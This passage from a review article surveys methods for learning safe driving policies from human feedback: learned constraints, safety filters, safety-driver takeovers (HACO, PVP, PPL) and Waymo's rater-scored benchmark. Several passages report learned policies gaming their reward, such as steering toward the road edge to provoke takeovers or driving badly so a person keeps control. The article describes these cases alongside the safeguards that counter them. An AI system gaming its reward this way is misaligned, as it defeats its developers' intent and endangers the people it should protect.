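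The team compared CoCoRL with methods that explain the demonstrations using only a reward, which includes the shared rules as a penalty. Cars trained with these methods mostly avoided crashes but broke the speed limit and drove too close to others, and both violations became much more frequent when the goal changed. A car that only copied the demonstrations couldn't go straight, because no driver had shown it how.

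CoCoRL's safety record depends partly on a default program that stops the car before the intersection and earns no reward. The car used this program when the search found no policy inside the safe region.

### PRESA: a constraint without a cost model

In *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026) argue that learning a reward model and a cost model first is risky for long drives, because the models' errors add up. A cost model that is off by 0.01 at each time step can be off by 5 in total after 500 steps. Their method, PRESA (Preference and Safety Alignment), instead trains the policy directly on people's feedback.

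Training starts with a reference policy that copies all the recorded driving, good and bad. PRESA then scores each clip by how much more likely the new policy π is than the reference policy to take the recorded actions:

score = sum over the clip of ln [π(action | state) / π_ref(action | state)]

The preference part uses the Bradley–Terry model with these scores in place of summed rewards. To fit the answers, the policy has to make the actions in preferred clips more likely.

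For the safety part, let u be a clip's score minus the average score of all clips. PRESA treats 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) as the probability that the clip is safe, so a policy matches the safety labels well if it favours the actions in safe clips and avoids those in unsafe ones. Each part also multiplies the score by its own constant. The complete objective is

minimise the preference loss, subject to: average probability of the correct safety label ≥ δ

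A Lagrange multiplier enforces this condition during training. Suppose a safe clip scores 2 above the average and an unsafe clip scores 1 above it. The correct labels then have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.27, which average 0.57. If δ is 0.9, the multiplier rises, and training puts more weight on making the actions in the unsafe clip less likely.

The value of δ measures how well the policy separates recorded clips, so a δ of 0.95 doesn't mean that 95% of drives will be safe. In one test, a simulated drone had to fly in a circle without breaking its safety limit. Its cost was 2.21 times the limit with δ at 0.55 and still 1.13 times the limit at 0.85. It fell below the limit only at 0.95, where it was 0.72 times the limit. The normalised reward fell from 0.60 to 0.54 over the same range. A developer therefore has to let the policy drive to find out which δ meets a given limit.

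### PRESA with answers from people

Gong and colleagues collected human labels for two tasks in highway-env: crossing an intersection and making a U-turn that requires lane changes. In both tasks, the car should reach its destination as fast as possible without a collision. To get varied driving, the team trained policies with different cost functions and saved versions of them at several stages.

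For each pair of clips, people judged which car did the task better, whether each clip was safe, and which clip was better overall. The team collected each kind of judgment in a separate session and shuffled the clips to limit how much one answer influenced the next. PRESA learned from the task and safety judgments. For comparison, the team trained a second policy on only the overall preferences, using contrastive preference learning, the method PRESA builds on to learn from preferences. They trained a third with an adapted version of Safe RLHF, a method for language models that first learns separate reward and cost models.

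People then judged the trained cars without knowing which method had produced each drive. Task scores are relative to PRESA:

| Training method | Intersection: task | Intersection: safe drives | U-turn: task | U-turn: safe drives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRESA | 1.00 | 87% | 1.00 | 83% |
| One overall preference | 0.95 | 80% | 0.87 | 73% |
| Safe RLHF, adapted | 0.92 | 70% | 0.82 | 55% |

The team evaluated ten drives per method in each of three training runs. If that means 30 drives per task, PRESA's lead over the overall preference is two safe drives at the intersection and three in the U-turn, which could easily be chance. Its larger lead over Safe RLHF is unlikely to be chance.

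PRESA also learned from more information, because each pair came with one preference and two safety labels, while the other method got a single answer. The experiment doesn't show whether asking separate questions would still work better if both methods used the same amount of people's time. Even the best policy drove unsafely in about one drive in seven. The team didn't report speeds, so the effect of the safety labels on travel time is unknown.

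Larger tests used a program instead of people to answer the questions. In nine tasks in the driving simulator MetaDrive, PRESA met the cost limit every time and averaged 0.51 times the limit. Safe RLHF averaged 1.25 times the limit but earned slightly more reward (0.37 against PRESA's 0.32). A method with access to the true reward and cost earned a reward of 0.42 and averaged 0.80 times the cost limit. PRESA was less reliable with simulated robots, where it broke the limit in 7 of 29 tasks. A hopping robot with a speed limit reached almost six times the permitted cost.

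### Shared limits among people with different goals

A developer may have plenty of preference data but no safety labels. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, consider a crowd whose members want different things but agree on what is unsafe. They assume each person's reward has an individual part, such as a preferred speed, and a shared part that subtracts K for every unsafe action.

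If K is large enough, everyone prefers any safe clip to any unsafe one. The condition is K > 2L · m, where L is the number of steps in a clip and m is the largest absolute value of an individual reward in a single step. For a clip of 20 steps with rewards between −1 and 1, K must exceed 40. The best possible driving in such a clip earns at most 40 points more than the worst, so no gain in speed can offset even one unsafe action.

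Lin and Brown prove that, with unlimited data, a single reward model fitted to the whole crowd's labels also ranks every safe clip above every unsafe one. But the model learns the majority's goals too. When one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, the model scored that group's preferred behaviour too highly. A policy trained on a mixture of this model and a new task's reward either became unsafe or performed poorly on tasks the majority didn't care about, depending on how the two were weighted.

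Their own method first uses a network to infer from each person's answers what kind of behaviour that person wants, then trains a skill for each kind. A second policy solves the new task by choosing among these skills, using only the task reward, so the method avoids adding the rewards together. Because every skill reflects the crowd's shared view of safety, the second policy has little opportunity to do something that everyone rejects.

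In six tasks with simulated robots, the two versions of this method had 2% and 3% of the safety cost of a policy trained only for the task. They earned 92% and 93% of the reward of a method that was given the true safety rule. A program generated all the preferences from reward functions that fit the assumption, and none of the tasks involved road traffic. Real drivers may agree less, especially about borderline cases like those on which DROPJ's two annotators disagreed.

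The method also has no adjustable limit. A developer who wants half as many violations can only try to get there indirectly, by keeping the second policy closer to the crowd's most typical behaviour.

### A filter that corrects a human racer

All of these methods change the policy during training. A safety filter instead changes individual actions while the car is driving, and it can also do so for a human driver. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025), by a team led from Princeton University, describes such a filter and its tests in the racing simulator Assetto Corsa.

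The filter uses a neural network that learned from simulated driving how much safety margin would remain after a given action. At each moment, it applies the action closest to the driver's own that doesn't reduce the margin too quickly. If the driver's action already meets this condition, the filter leaves it unchanged. For example, if the current margin is 1.0 and may fall by at most 20% in one step, and full throttle would reduce it to 0.5 but 70% throttle to 0.8, the filter applies 70%. A conventional filter waits until the last moment and then overrides the driver abruptly.

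In the user study, people drove more safely and were more satisfied with the new filter than without help, with no loss of comfort or sense of control. Compared with a conventional filter, the new filter gave them a stronger sense of control, more comfort and more satisfaction, and was similarly robust.

Here, engineers define what counts as failure, and the participants instead judge how the help feels. A filter like this could also check a learned policy's actions. It acts at every moment, which addresses a weakness of limits that apply only on average. However, it still relies on a learned estimate, which can be wrong in situations missing from its training data.

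### Unseen states, averages and rare violations

A learned limit is least reliable where nobody has labelled any driving. Training makes this worse, because a policy that searches for speed will find places where the cost model underestimates the danger. Gong and colleagues prove that a policy that correctly separates enough recorded clips will also do well on new clips from the same source. They conclude that it will stay safe in use, but a policy that drives differently from the recorded cars produces clips that the proof doesn't cover. Chirra and colleagues reduce this problem by asking for new labels during training, while PRESA works with a fixed set of recordings.

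Most of these limits also hold only on average. CoCoRL's test allowed collisions in 5% of steps. Ignoring the discount factor, a car could be in collision for one step of every 20-step drive, and so crash on every trip, without exceeding the limit. The test shows that the method can recover a hidden limit, but this limit would be too loose for real roads.

"Unsafe" labels are also less reliable when violations are rare. If one clip in 1,000 is unsafe, 10,000 labeled clips include about ten real violations. A person who wrongly calls 1% of the safe clips unsafe adds about 100 false ones, so more than nine in ten of the "unsafe" labels are wrong. Unsafe clips were far more common in the experiments. One of PRESA's robot datasets contained 15,955 unsafe clips and 4,045 safe ones under its strictest limit.

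PRESA weights safe and unsafe labels differently to correct imbalances between them. Without these weights, its average cost in four robot tasks rose from 0.29 to 3.72 times the limit. However, giving a few violations more weight also magnifies any labelling errors among them. In eight robot tasks, PRESA's average cost was twice the limit with 100 labelled pairs, and it took about 2,000 pairs to bring it below the limit.

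Wrong labels can also reduce safety without the developer noticing. When Lin and Brown flipped some of the crowd's answers at random, their robots became less safe but performed their tasks about as well as before.

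## Learning from a safety driver's takeovers

When developers test a learned policy on a road, a safety driver usually sits behind the wheel, ready to take control. Takeovers therefore provide feedback on the policy without anyone labeling recordings afterwards. The driver's steering and braking during a takeover also show what the policy should have done.

### A real car on a private road

In *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2018), Kendall, Hawke and colleagues describe what they call the first real car driven by deep reinforcement learning, which uses a neural network as the policy. The British company Wayve ran the experiment with a two-seat electric Renault Twizy, one camera and 250 metres of private road. The reward at each step was the car's forward speed, and a run ended when the safety driver took control, so the total reward was the distance driven before a takeover. After each takeover,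 the safety driver steered the car back to the middle of the lane while the program updated the policy.

A car that only drove straight needed 11 takeovers on this road. The best policy trained directly on camera images needed one, after 37 minutes of training. A version that first compressed the images needed none after 11 training runs, which took 15 minutes and covered less than 200 metres.

The safety driver also decided which takeovers counted. If a run ended because another driver wanted to use the road, an "undo" command deleted the run and restored the earlier policy.

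This reward measures how far the car gets before one particular safety driver loses confidence in it. It does not distinguish a slow drift out of the lane from a near-crash, and it does not account for comfort or the destination. Kendall and colleagues note that a policy could increase its reward by avoiding difficult manoeuvres, such as turning across oncoming traffic. They also note that takeovers become rare as the policy improves, and so provide less signal to learn from.

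The reward can also favor driving faster even when this causes more takeovers. Training used a discount factor of 0.9 per step, so a car that drives at a constant speed v and never needs a takeover has a total discounted reward of v / (1 − 0.9) = 10v. If each step ends in a takeover with probability p, the expected total is v / (0.1 + 0.9p). A car that drives twice as fast therefore earns more than one that never needs a takeover, as long as fewer than one in nine of its steps ends in a takeover. The team limited this effect by also ending any run in which the car exceeded 10 km/h.

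According to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive, Wayve's team wrote that a car could start at 95% of the quality of a human driver, improve through takeovers and perhaps become "super-human" within months. The following year, Wayve (2019) described a system that focused on copying human driving.

### HACO: learning from what the person does next

Wayve's reward depends on when the safety driver takes over but not on how that person then drives. Human-AI Copilot Optimization (HACO) uses both. In *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, Li, Peng and Zhou (2022) had a person watch a simulated car and press a paddle beside the steering wheel to take over. At every step of a takeover, the program records the person's action, which moves the car, and the action the policy would have chosen.

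HACO needs no reward function. It trains a value function Q(s, a), a network that scores action a in state s. On takeover steps, training minimises

Q(s, policy's action) − Q(s, person's action)

When the safety driver takes over, training raises the score of the driver's action and lowers the score of the policy's. Temporal-difference learning then spreads these scores to the rest of the drive by moving each action's score towards the discounted score of the next action. An action can therefore score well without a takeover if it leads to a state where the next action scores well. The policy learns to choose high-scoring actions, with a bonus for varying them so that it keeps exploring.

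Because the person's actions score highly, the policy can benefit from making the person take over, which it can do by steering towards the edge of the road. When Li and colleagues removed HACO's safeguard against this, the trained car drove straight towards the road boundary and didn't complete any test drives.

The safeguard is a cost at the first step of each takeover:

cost = 1 − cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the policy's action and the person's, with each action treated as an arrow whose components are steering and acceleration. If the policy accelerates straight ahead and the person brakes, the arrows point in opposite directions and the cost is 2. If both arrows point the same way, the cost is 0. The cost applies only at the first step of a takeover, because the policy's action at that step prompted the person to take over. A second value function estimates the future total of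 these costs, and the policy learns to maximise the first value minus the second. HACO subtracts the cost at a fixed rate, which penalises takeovers but doesn't limit them.

With a simpler penalty of 1 per takeover, the trained car never left its starting point. Li and colleagues explain that people react late, so the policy may already be correcting its mistake when the person takes over, and a fixed penalty then penalizes the correction. With the cosine formula, the penalty is small if the policy and the person are taking similar actions.

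However, the formula compares only the directions of the two arrows, not their lengths. If the policy drives straight ahead at full throttle and the person takes over to continue at 20% throttle, the takeover cost is zero, so it does not discourage the excess speed. The value function still assigns a higher value to the person's gentler action.

### Proxy Value Propagation: fixed scores for both actions

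HACO's first objective widens the gap between two scores without limiting their size. Proxy Value Propagation (PVP), from *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2023), instead sets fixed targets on takeover steps, +1 for the person's action and −1 for the policy's. PVP also uses temporal-difference learning to spread these values to the steps without takeovers. The −1 discourages the policy from provoking takeovers, so PVP has no separate penalty for them.

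The team also considered treating the numbers as rewards, but the program can only credit a reward to the action that moved the car, which during a takeover is always the person's. Every takeover step would therefore earn +1, and the policy would learn to drive badly so that the person kept driving. In preliminary tests, a policy trained this way learned nothing useful.

PVP draws half of each training batch from takeovers, however rare they have become. Without this rule, the policy sometimes lost the ability to pull away at the start of a drive, because the person's demonstrations of it were so short. PVP also removes the random variation that many algorithms add to a policy's actions, because a car that jitters is tiring to supervise. In the CARLA simulator, restoring this randomness nearly doubled the number of steps the person had to drive and cut the success rate from 73% to 20%.

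### Turning one takeover into several preferences

A careful person takes over before the car is in danger, so the recordings contain few dangerous states. The policy may still reach such states when it drives alone. Predictive Preference Learning (PPL), which Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, introduced, fills this gap with predicted states:

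1. Once a second, a program predicts where the car will be over the next ten steps if it keeps repeating its current action. The path appears on the screen as a row of dots.
2. The person takes over if the path leads to a crash, off the road or somewhere else undesirable.
3. At each step of the takeover, the program records the person's action and the action the policy would have chosen. It then predicts the next L states that the policy's action would have led to.
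4. For the current state and each of these L states, the program stores a preference for the person's action over the policy's.

Suppose the car is heading straight for a parked van and the person steers left when the van is 12 metres away. With L = 4, the program might predict the car at 11, 10, 9 and 8 metres from the van. It stores five preferences for steering left over driving straight, although the person expressed only the first.

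Training fits the policy to these preferences directly, without a reward model. For a stored state s, the loss is

−ln [1 / (1 + exp(−β · D))], where D = ln π(person's action | s) − ln π(policy's action | s)

The loss falls as the policy makes the person's action more likely relative to its own earlier choice. The constant β is 0.1, so the loss's effect on the policy weakens slowly. Even when the policy makes the person's action 100 times as likely as its own, the formula gives the preference a probability of only 0.61. A second loss trains the policy to copy the person's actions in the states where the person drove. With a simulated expert, the success rate was 81% with both losses, 42% with the copying loss alone and 4% with the preference loss alone.

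If L is too small, the stored preferences miss the dangerous states, and if it is too large, they may be wrong, because a gentle turn that works 12 metres from the van may be useless at 3 metres, where a person would brake. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse the policy is than the person. One term covers the mismatch between the stored states and those the policy visits, which shrinks as L increases, and the other covers errors in the stored preferences, which grow. In MetaDrive, the success rate rose as L increased from 2 to 4 and eventually fell at higher values. Four steps correspond to 0.4 seconds, which suggests that a person's correction soon goes out of date.

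Crude predictions can work nearly as well as those from the full simulator. The success rate was 78% with a simple model of the car's motion that assumed all other traffic stood still, compared with 81% with the full simulator.

### Results with real people

HACO and PVP both used MetaDrive with 50 road scenes for training and 50 others for testing. One person supervised each training run. Five students with driving licences and video game experience took part in the PVP study. The reinforcement learning baselines, SAC and TD3, used a hand-written reward:

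| Training method | Steps driven in training | Steps driven by a person | Crashes in training | Success in new scenes | Crashes per drive in new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO | 30,000 | 8,316 | 30 | 83% | 0.79 |
| PVP | 40,000 | 14,600 | 77 | 86% | 0.90 |
| SAC, crash penalty | 1,000,000 | 0 | 2,760 | 82% | 0.73 |
| SAC, crash limit | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,840 | 73% | 0.72 |
| TD3, crash penalty | 1,000,000 | 0 | 1,740 | 70% | 0.47 |

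Takeovers made training much faster, since HACO needed about 50 minutes of a person's time. They also reduced crashes in training by a factor of more than 20, mostly because training took fewer driving steps. Per 1,000 steps, HACO had 1.0 crashes and PVP 1.9, compared with 1.7 for TD3 and 2.8 for SAC with a crash penalty. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the takeover methods, because the baselines' averages include many steps after the policy had learned to drive.

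In new scenes, the trained HACO and PVP policies reached their destination slightly more often than the baselines, but they averaged more crashes per drive than any of the three baselines in the table. The human drivers used as a reference averaged 0.16 crashes per drive in the HACO study and 0.39 in the PVP study, well below any of the policies.

HACO's policies also drove slowly and often gave way at junctions. According to Li and colleagues, this is because people usually rescue a car by slowing it down. The takeover data therefore contain a lot of braking, and the policy learns to brake where an ordinary driver wouldn't.

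In CARLA, Li and colleagues trained HACO in one town and tested it in another. It succeeded on 35% of drives after 8,000 steps, and the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO matched that rate after 500,000. HACO's average safety cost was 11.8, compared with 80.8 for PPO. Peng and colleagues reached a 73% success rate in CARLA after 24,000 steps, 6,600 of them driven by a person, while PPO and TD3 failed every test drive after a million steps. But they trained and tested in the same town, so this result is little evidence of how well their method would work on unfamiliar roads.

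Results for the same method can vary greatly between studies. HACO reached 83% in its original study, where the person used a steering wheel, but only 14% in a comparison in the PVP study where people used a keyboard, apparently in a single run. The controls may explain part of the gap, as may the person's skill and habits. Peng and colleagues also report the best version saved during each PVP run, which makes PVP's results look somewhat better than those of a typical final policy.

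A later version of PVP worked on real robots, though not on cars. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) used it to train a wheeled delivery robot in a corridor within 15 minutes, including about seven minutes of supervision. In 20 trials of each task, the robot avoided a walking person 90% of the time and always stopped when someone suddenly stepped in front of it. A policy that only copied a similar amount of human driving succeeded in 45% of trials on the first task and 60% on the second.

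### Results with a simulated expert

Experiments with people are slow, so many researchers use a trained policy as a simulated expert. In the PPL study, this expert took over whenever the predicted path included a crash or left the road, or when the car was too slow. Cai and colleagues tested the same methods with five students and with the simulated expert, which makes it possible to compare the two after 10,000 training steps in MetaDrive:

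| Method | Steps driven by a person | Success, real people | Steps driven by simulated expert | Success, simulated expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% | 1,800 | 81% |
| PVP | 4,900 | 46% | 2,500 | 56% |
| HACO | 6,300 | 11% | 2,600 | 36% |

PPL did best with both. It led PVP by 30 percentage points with real people and needed about 40% fewer steps of human driving. Training took 12 minutes.

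All three methods did better with the simulated expert than with people and needed less driving from it, even though it completed only 83% of its own drives and the people completed 95%. A likely reason for the better results is that a program applies the same rule every time and never reacts late. Results from a simulated expert alone therefore probably overstate how well a method would work with people.

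### Why a person takes over, and when

The methods treat a takeover as a sign that the policy chose badly and the absence of one as approval, but people also take over for other reasons. Participants in the PVP study were supposed to take over when they saw danger or a traffic violation, and also whenever the car did something they wouldn't have done themselves. A cautious person takes over when the policy would have driven safely, and the takeover prevents anyone from seeing that it would have. The policy then learns that person's margin of safety and driving style along with the rules of the road.

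Early takeovers can still be useful. In the simulator that Wayve used to prepare its experiment, ending a run at an early sign of trouble produced better policies. HACO likewise worked better when the person took over often and briefly. In a single run with fewer, longer takeovers, its success rate was only 40%.

Late takeovers do more harm, because PVP then penalises the wrong action. Suppose the policy swerves towards the kerb, and the person takes over half a second later, just as the policy starts to straighten up. PVP gives straightening up a value of −1 and leaves the swerve unlabelled. Temporal-difference learning can even give the swerve a high value, because it led to a state in which the person's action is worth +1. With ten steps a second and a discount factor of 0.99, that value could reach 0.95. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that PVP does not explicitly allow for the person's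 delay.

HACO's cosine cost handles this case somewhat better. It is almost zero for straightening up, because the person is doing the same. But temporal-difference learning then has no cost to pass back to the swerve, so the real mistake also goes unpenalised. PPL tackles the delay itself by showing the person where the car is heading a second in advance. The delay matters more at higher speeds, because in half a second a car travels 1.4 metres at Wayve's limit of 10 km/h and 14 metres at 100 km/h.

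Fatigue leads to missed takeovers. Peng and colleagues show that the share of undesired actions during training is at most

κ + ε · ψ

where κ is the share of steps on which the policy errs and the person fails to take over, ε is the person's own error rate, and ψ is the share of steps the person drives. With κ = 0.2%, ε = 1% and ψ = 40%, the limit is 0.6%. If the policy improves and ψ falls to 5%, the limit is 0.25%, and missed takeovers account for most of it. A person who has watched a car drive well for an hour probably pays less attention, so κ may rise just when it matters most. The bound covers only supervised training and doesn't apply to the policy once it drives alone.

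The studies kept sessions to about an hour, with at least three hours of rest afterwards. Participants rated how relaxed they felt while training each policy on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 4.7 for PVP and 2.3 for HACO. Real supervision shifts are likely to be longer and duller.

In *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration*, Huang, Sheng and Chen (2024) try to limit the damage from a tired or distracted person. Their method compares the person's action with that of a physics-based traffic model and carries out whichever has the higher estimated value. They argue that the trained policy will then perform at least as well as the traffic model, even if the person drives badly. But the value estimates are learned, so the method can choose the worse action where they are inaccurate.

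### When the policy asks for help

Another way to reduce fatigue is to have the system determine when to request human help. Earlier methods train several copies of the policy and request help when their actions differ widely. This disagreement measures how unfamiliar a situation is rather than how dangerous it is. In one MetaDrive example, such a method didn't request help when the car in front suddenly turned, but did on a bend that the policy could already handle.

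*Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) proposes AIM, a method that learns when an expert would take over. The expert supervises the first two drives in full. AIM then trains a value function that is low for the expert's actions and high for policy actions that differ clearly from them. AIM hands control to the expert when the value of the policy's action exceeds the values for 95% of the states the policy has recently driven through, and returns control once the policy's action is close to the expert's. As the policy improves, fewer of its actions differ from the expert's and the values fall.

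With a budget of 2,000 expert steps in MetaDrive, AIM reached a success rate of 82%, compared with the expert's 84%. Two methods that request help when the policy is uncertain reached 58% and 60%, and PVP reached 62%. PVP's budget included every step on which the expert watched the car, but AIM's included only the steps on which the expert was needed, so AIM could train on 7,700 steps and PVP on 2,000.

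This way of counting assumes that nobody has to watch the car between requests. The expert in these tests was a program, which responds instantly. A person who has looked away needs time to understand the situation before taking the wheel, while the car keeps moving. AIM also can't request help for a danger it fails to recognise. Peng and colleagues warn that methods of this kind could expose people in a real car to considerable risk. On a public road, a safety driver would still have to watch throughout, so AIM would reduce how often that person drives but not how long they must pay attention.

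## Trajectories scored by trained raters

A takeover shows that a safety driver disliked what the car was doing, but not how serious the mistake was or which alternative would have been best. Trained raters can judge both if they see several possible paths for the same moment. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset that Waymo, the US driverless taxi company, built this way. It contains 4,021 recordings, each 20 seconds long, of rare events such as a person falling off a scooter or a flock of birds on the road.

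The dataset is meant for end-to-end driving, in which a single model turns camera images into a planned path. In an open-loop test, the model receives images from eight cameras, the car's motion over the past four seconds and a command to go left, right or straight on. It plans the car's path for the next five seconds.

### How 64 candidate paths become three

Waymo's team searched its driving logs with hand-written rules and an AI model that interprets images, and people then removed the ordinary scenes. In one set of logs covering 6.4 million miles, the search flagged 6,888 miles as unusual. People kept about 30% of those miles, so such events make up about 0.03% of the driving.

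A labeller next watches each recording in full to choose its critical moment. The labeller decides what the car should have done and finds the earliest frame in which the cameras show the event. The labeller is instructed to pick a frame in which the recorded car has already begun to respond, for example by braking. This may make the test easier, because the car's past motion then gives the policy a hint about the right response.

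For that moment, a motion prediction model generates up to 64 paths. A program sorts them by speed, acceleration and lane changes and keeps a varied sample, usually fewer than 12. A labeller picks three of these. At least one must be a good response, and the other two should differ from it and may be worse.

The raters see the map, the camera images and the three paths. They can also play the recording forward to check how each path fits with what other road users did next. This gives them hindsight that the policy lacks. It also means they judge each path against traffic that was reacting to the recorded car, which may have driven differently.

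Waymo has published the ratings for 479 validation recordings and keeps those for the 1,505 test recordings secret. The other 2,037 recordings are for training and come with only the path the car took.

### Two points for danger, one for delay

Every path starts with 10 points, and the rater deducts points for faults:

| Criterion | Typical fault | Deduction |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | A collision or near miss | 2 |
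| Legality | Breaking a traffic law | 2 |
| Reaction time | Responding too late | 2 |
| Braking | Needless, sudden or overly cautious braking | 1 |
| Efficiency | Hesitating, or overreacting to a distant road user | 1 |

The deductions add up, and a rater may take off more when a path has several faults at once.

This rubric is a penalty in the sense of the first section, and it trades off danger against delay at a fixed rate. A path scores 8 if the car brakes needlessly and then hesitates. It also scores 8 if the car makes swift progress but narrowly misses a pedestrian, unless the rater deducts more for the near miss. The PDM score, by contrast, is zero for a plan in which the car hits a pedestrian and is at fault.

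The standard deductions also don't distinguish a near miss from a crash. A crash often also involves a late reaction and a broken traffic law, which brings the score down to 4. A path with one fault of every kind still scores 2. Xu and colleagues treat 6 as the minimum for a safe and feasible path, and the best of the three paths always reached it. But a path with a near miss and a late reaction also scores 6 if the rater makes only the standard deductions.

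### The Rater Feedback Score

A policy's plan will rarely match one of the three rated paths exactly, so Waymo uses a formula to carry the ratings over to nearby plans. The Rater Feedback Score compares the positions on the plan and on each rated path after 3 and 5 seconds. Let s be the rating of a path, Δlng the distance between the two positions along the direction of travel, and Δlat the distance sideways. With the tolerances τlng and τlat,

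score = s × 0.1^max(d − 1, 0), where d = max(Δlng / τlng, Δlat / τlat)

A plan within both tolerances has a d of 1 or less and receives the full rating. Beyond that, the score falls steeply, and at twice the tolerance only a tenth of the rating remains. The full tolerances are:

| | After 3 seconds | After 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Along the direction of travel | 4.0 m | 7.2 m |
| Sideways | 1.0 m | 1.8 m |

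They shrink at low speed. If v is the speed in metres per second at the start of the rated path, the formula multiplies them by 0.5 when v is below 1.4, by 1 when v is 11 or more, and otherwise by

0.5 + 0.5 × (v − 1.4) / 9.6

At each of the two times, the program takes the highest score from the three rated paths. It then averages the two scores and raises any average below 4 to 4.

Suppose a car is travelling at 6.2 m/s, or 22 km/h, behind a cyclist. On the path rated 10, the car slows and follows the cyclist. The speed factor is 0.5 + 0.5 × 4.8 / 9.6 = 0.75, so the tolerances along the road are 3.0 m after 3 seconds and 5.4 m after 5 seconds. The policy's plan slows the car less. After 3 seconds, the plan is 2.4 m ahead of the rated path, within the tolerance, so it scores 10. After 5 seconds, it is 8.1 m ahead, so d is 8.1 / 5.4 = 1.5 and the score is 10 × 0.1^0.5 = 3.2. If the other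 two rated paths are too far away to matter, the plan's final score is (10 + 3.2) / 2 = 6.6.

Waymo's challenge page, *Vision-based End-to-End Driving*, defines the score slightly differently from the paper. On the page, a plan takes the rating of the closest path rather than the best result from any path, and the minimum of 4 applies only to plans outside the tolerances. A plan that closely follows a path rated 2 therefore scores 2 under the page's definition and 4 under the paper's.

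### Tolerances, the floor and leaving the road

The tolerances are the same for a car that is too far forward as for one that is too far back, although being too far forward is usually more dangerous. For example, a car might be travelling at 11 m/s (40 km/h) towards a person lying on the road 25 metres ahead. On the path rated 10, the car brakes at 3 m/s² and stops about 5 metres short of the person. A plan that brakes at only 2.24 m/s² hits the person at about 11 km/h. This plan also scores 10, because it is only 3.4 metres ahead of the rated path after 3 seconds and 6.8 metres ahead after 5 seconds. By the web page's definition, it would score lower only if the raters had also given a lower score to a path closer to it. Waymo explains on the page that the tolerance along the road is so generous because depth estimates from cameras are imprecise.

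The floor of 4 causes a different problem: a collision and a sensible manoeuvre that the raters never saw can both score 4. A plan drops to the floor once it exceeds the tolerances around a 10-rated path by about 40%, which at higher speeds means 2.5 metres to the side after 5 seconds. Xu and colleagues show a plan that scores 4 because it turns right where all three rated paths turn left. A policy that scores 10 in 95% of scenes and 4 in the rest averages 9.7, whether the plans that score 4 are harmless or would cause fatal crashes.

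Raters can allow for exceptions that a fixed formula gets wrong. Xu and colleagues point out that a car may have good reason to drive partly off the road to avoid an accident, but the PDM score would give such a plan zero. A constraint that allows no time off the road would also forbid this. The PDM score also needs the exact positions of all obstacles, which are hard to mark for a flock of birds.

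### Distance from the recorded path

Xu and colleagues found only a weak relation between the Rater Feedback Score and the average displacement error, the plan's distance from the recorded path, across 19 policies that other teams had submitted. WayNet had one of the smallest errors but a lower rater score than most, while HMVLM had a larger error than many others but ranked near the top on rater score.

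The supplement to the conference version, *WOD-E2E* (2026), compares the raters' score and distance from the recorded path with results from a simulator. The simulated car followed each rated path while traffic reacted to it, and a program checked for collisions, leaving the road, lack of progress and similar faults. The best path by the raters' score was also the simulator's best 82% of the time, compared with 51% for distance from the recorded path. If the simulator ranked three paths per scene, a random choice would match its best path 33% of the time.

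This is good evidence for the raters' judgement. It is weaker evidence for the formula, because the simulated car drove the rated paths, so the tolerances and the floor hardly applied. The test also covers only a few seconds along a fixed path, so a policy's errors cannot add up.

### Training on the ratings

*Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025) used the Rater Feedback Score as a reward. Its policy is a language model with 3 billion parameters that also takes images as input. The policy first learned to copy human driving from 83 hours of ordinary trips in Japan and 11 hours of rare events from Waymo's data, then trained on the 479 rated validation scenes with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each scene, it generated eight plans, and training made those that scored above the group's average more likely.

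The reward raised the score on the secret test set from 7.91 to 7.99, and the policy ranked first in Waymo's 2025 challenge. The policy would have beaten every other entry even without this step, so copying a lot of human driving contributed more than the ratings did. Leaving out the Japanese trips lowered the score on the validation scenes before GRPO from 8.12 to 7.95.

On those same scenes, the paths the cars actually took scored only 8.13. A policy that copied them perfectly would score the same, but training with a reward can, in principle, teach a policy to drive in ways the raters liked more. If all eight plans for a scene score 4, the floor, GRPO can't learn to prefer any of them, even if one hits a cyclist and another merely stops too early.

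Xu and colleagues argue that training works best when the reward matches the final test. They cite AutoVLA, which used distance from the recorded path as its reward and gained less from this stage of training. But the two policies also learned from different recordings and different text descriptions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

Waymo held no formal challenge in 2026 but has kept its leaderboards open, according to Waymo's *Challenges*. In October 2026, Seo and Joa's *How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* reported the highest score among published methods, above the previous best, DriveMA-4B. Seo and Joa used an existing driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, which writes out its reasoning before it plans a path. They left the model unchanged and trained a small controller on 120 rated scenes to adjust how strongly this reasoning influences the plan.

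| Policy | Score on the secret test set |
|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 7.556 |
| HMVLM | 7.736 |
| Poutine | 7.986 |
| DriveMA-4B | 8.079 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 with the controller | 8.135 |

The lead over Poutine is 0.15 points. That difference could come from one fewer needless braking in every seven scenes, one fewer safety fault in every 13, or one plan in 40 improving from the minimum score to a perfect one. The average doesn't show which of these happened.

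Seo and Joa also tested their system in a simulator, where it completed 262 of 300 scenes without an at-fault collision or leaving the road, compared with 252 for the unmodified model. But the controller in that test had learned from distance to recorded paths, so the result doesn't show that training on people's ratings makes a car safer.

### Public preferences and ranked traffic rules

Waymo's ratings come from trained staff who follow a rubric. The driverless car company Motional instead asked members of the public which of two drives was more reasonable and let them decide what "reasonable" meant. For *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) simulated 92 traffic scenes, with 576 ways of driving through them. Sixty-five people recruited online compared 1,682 pairs of videos and gave 40,560 answers, or about 24 per pair. All had driven more than 20,000 miles in North America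 and passed a test with easy comparisons.

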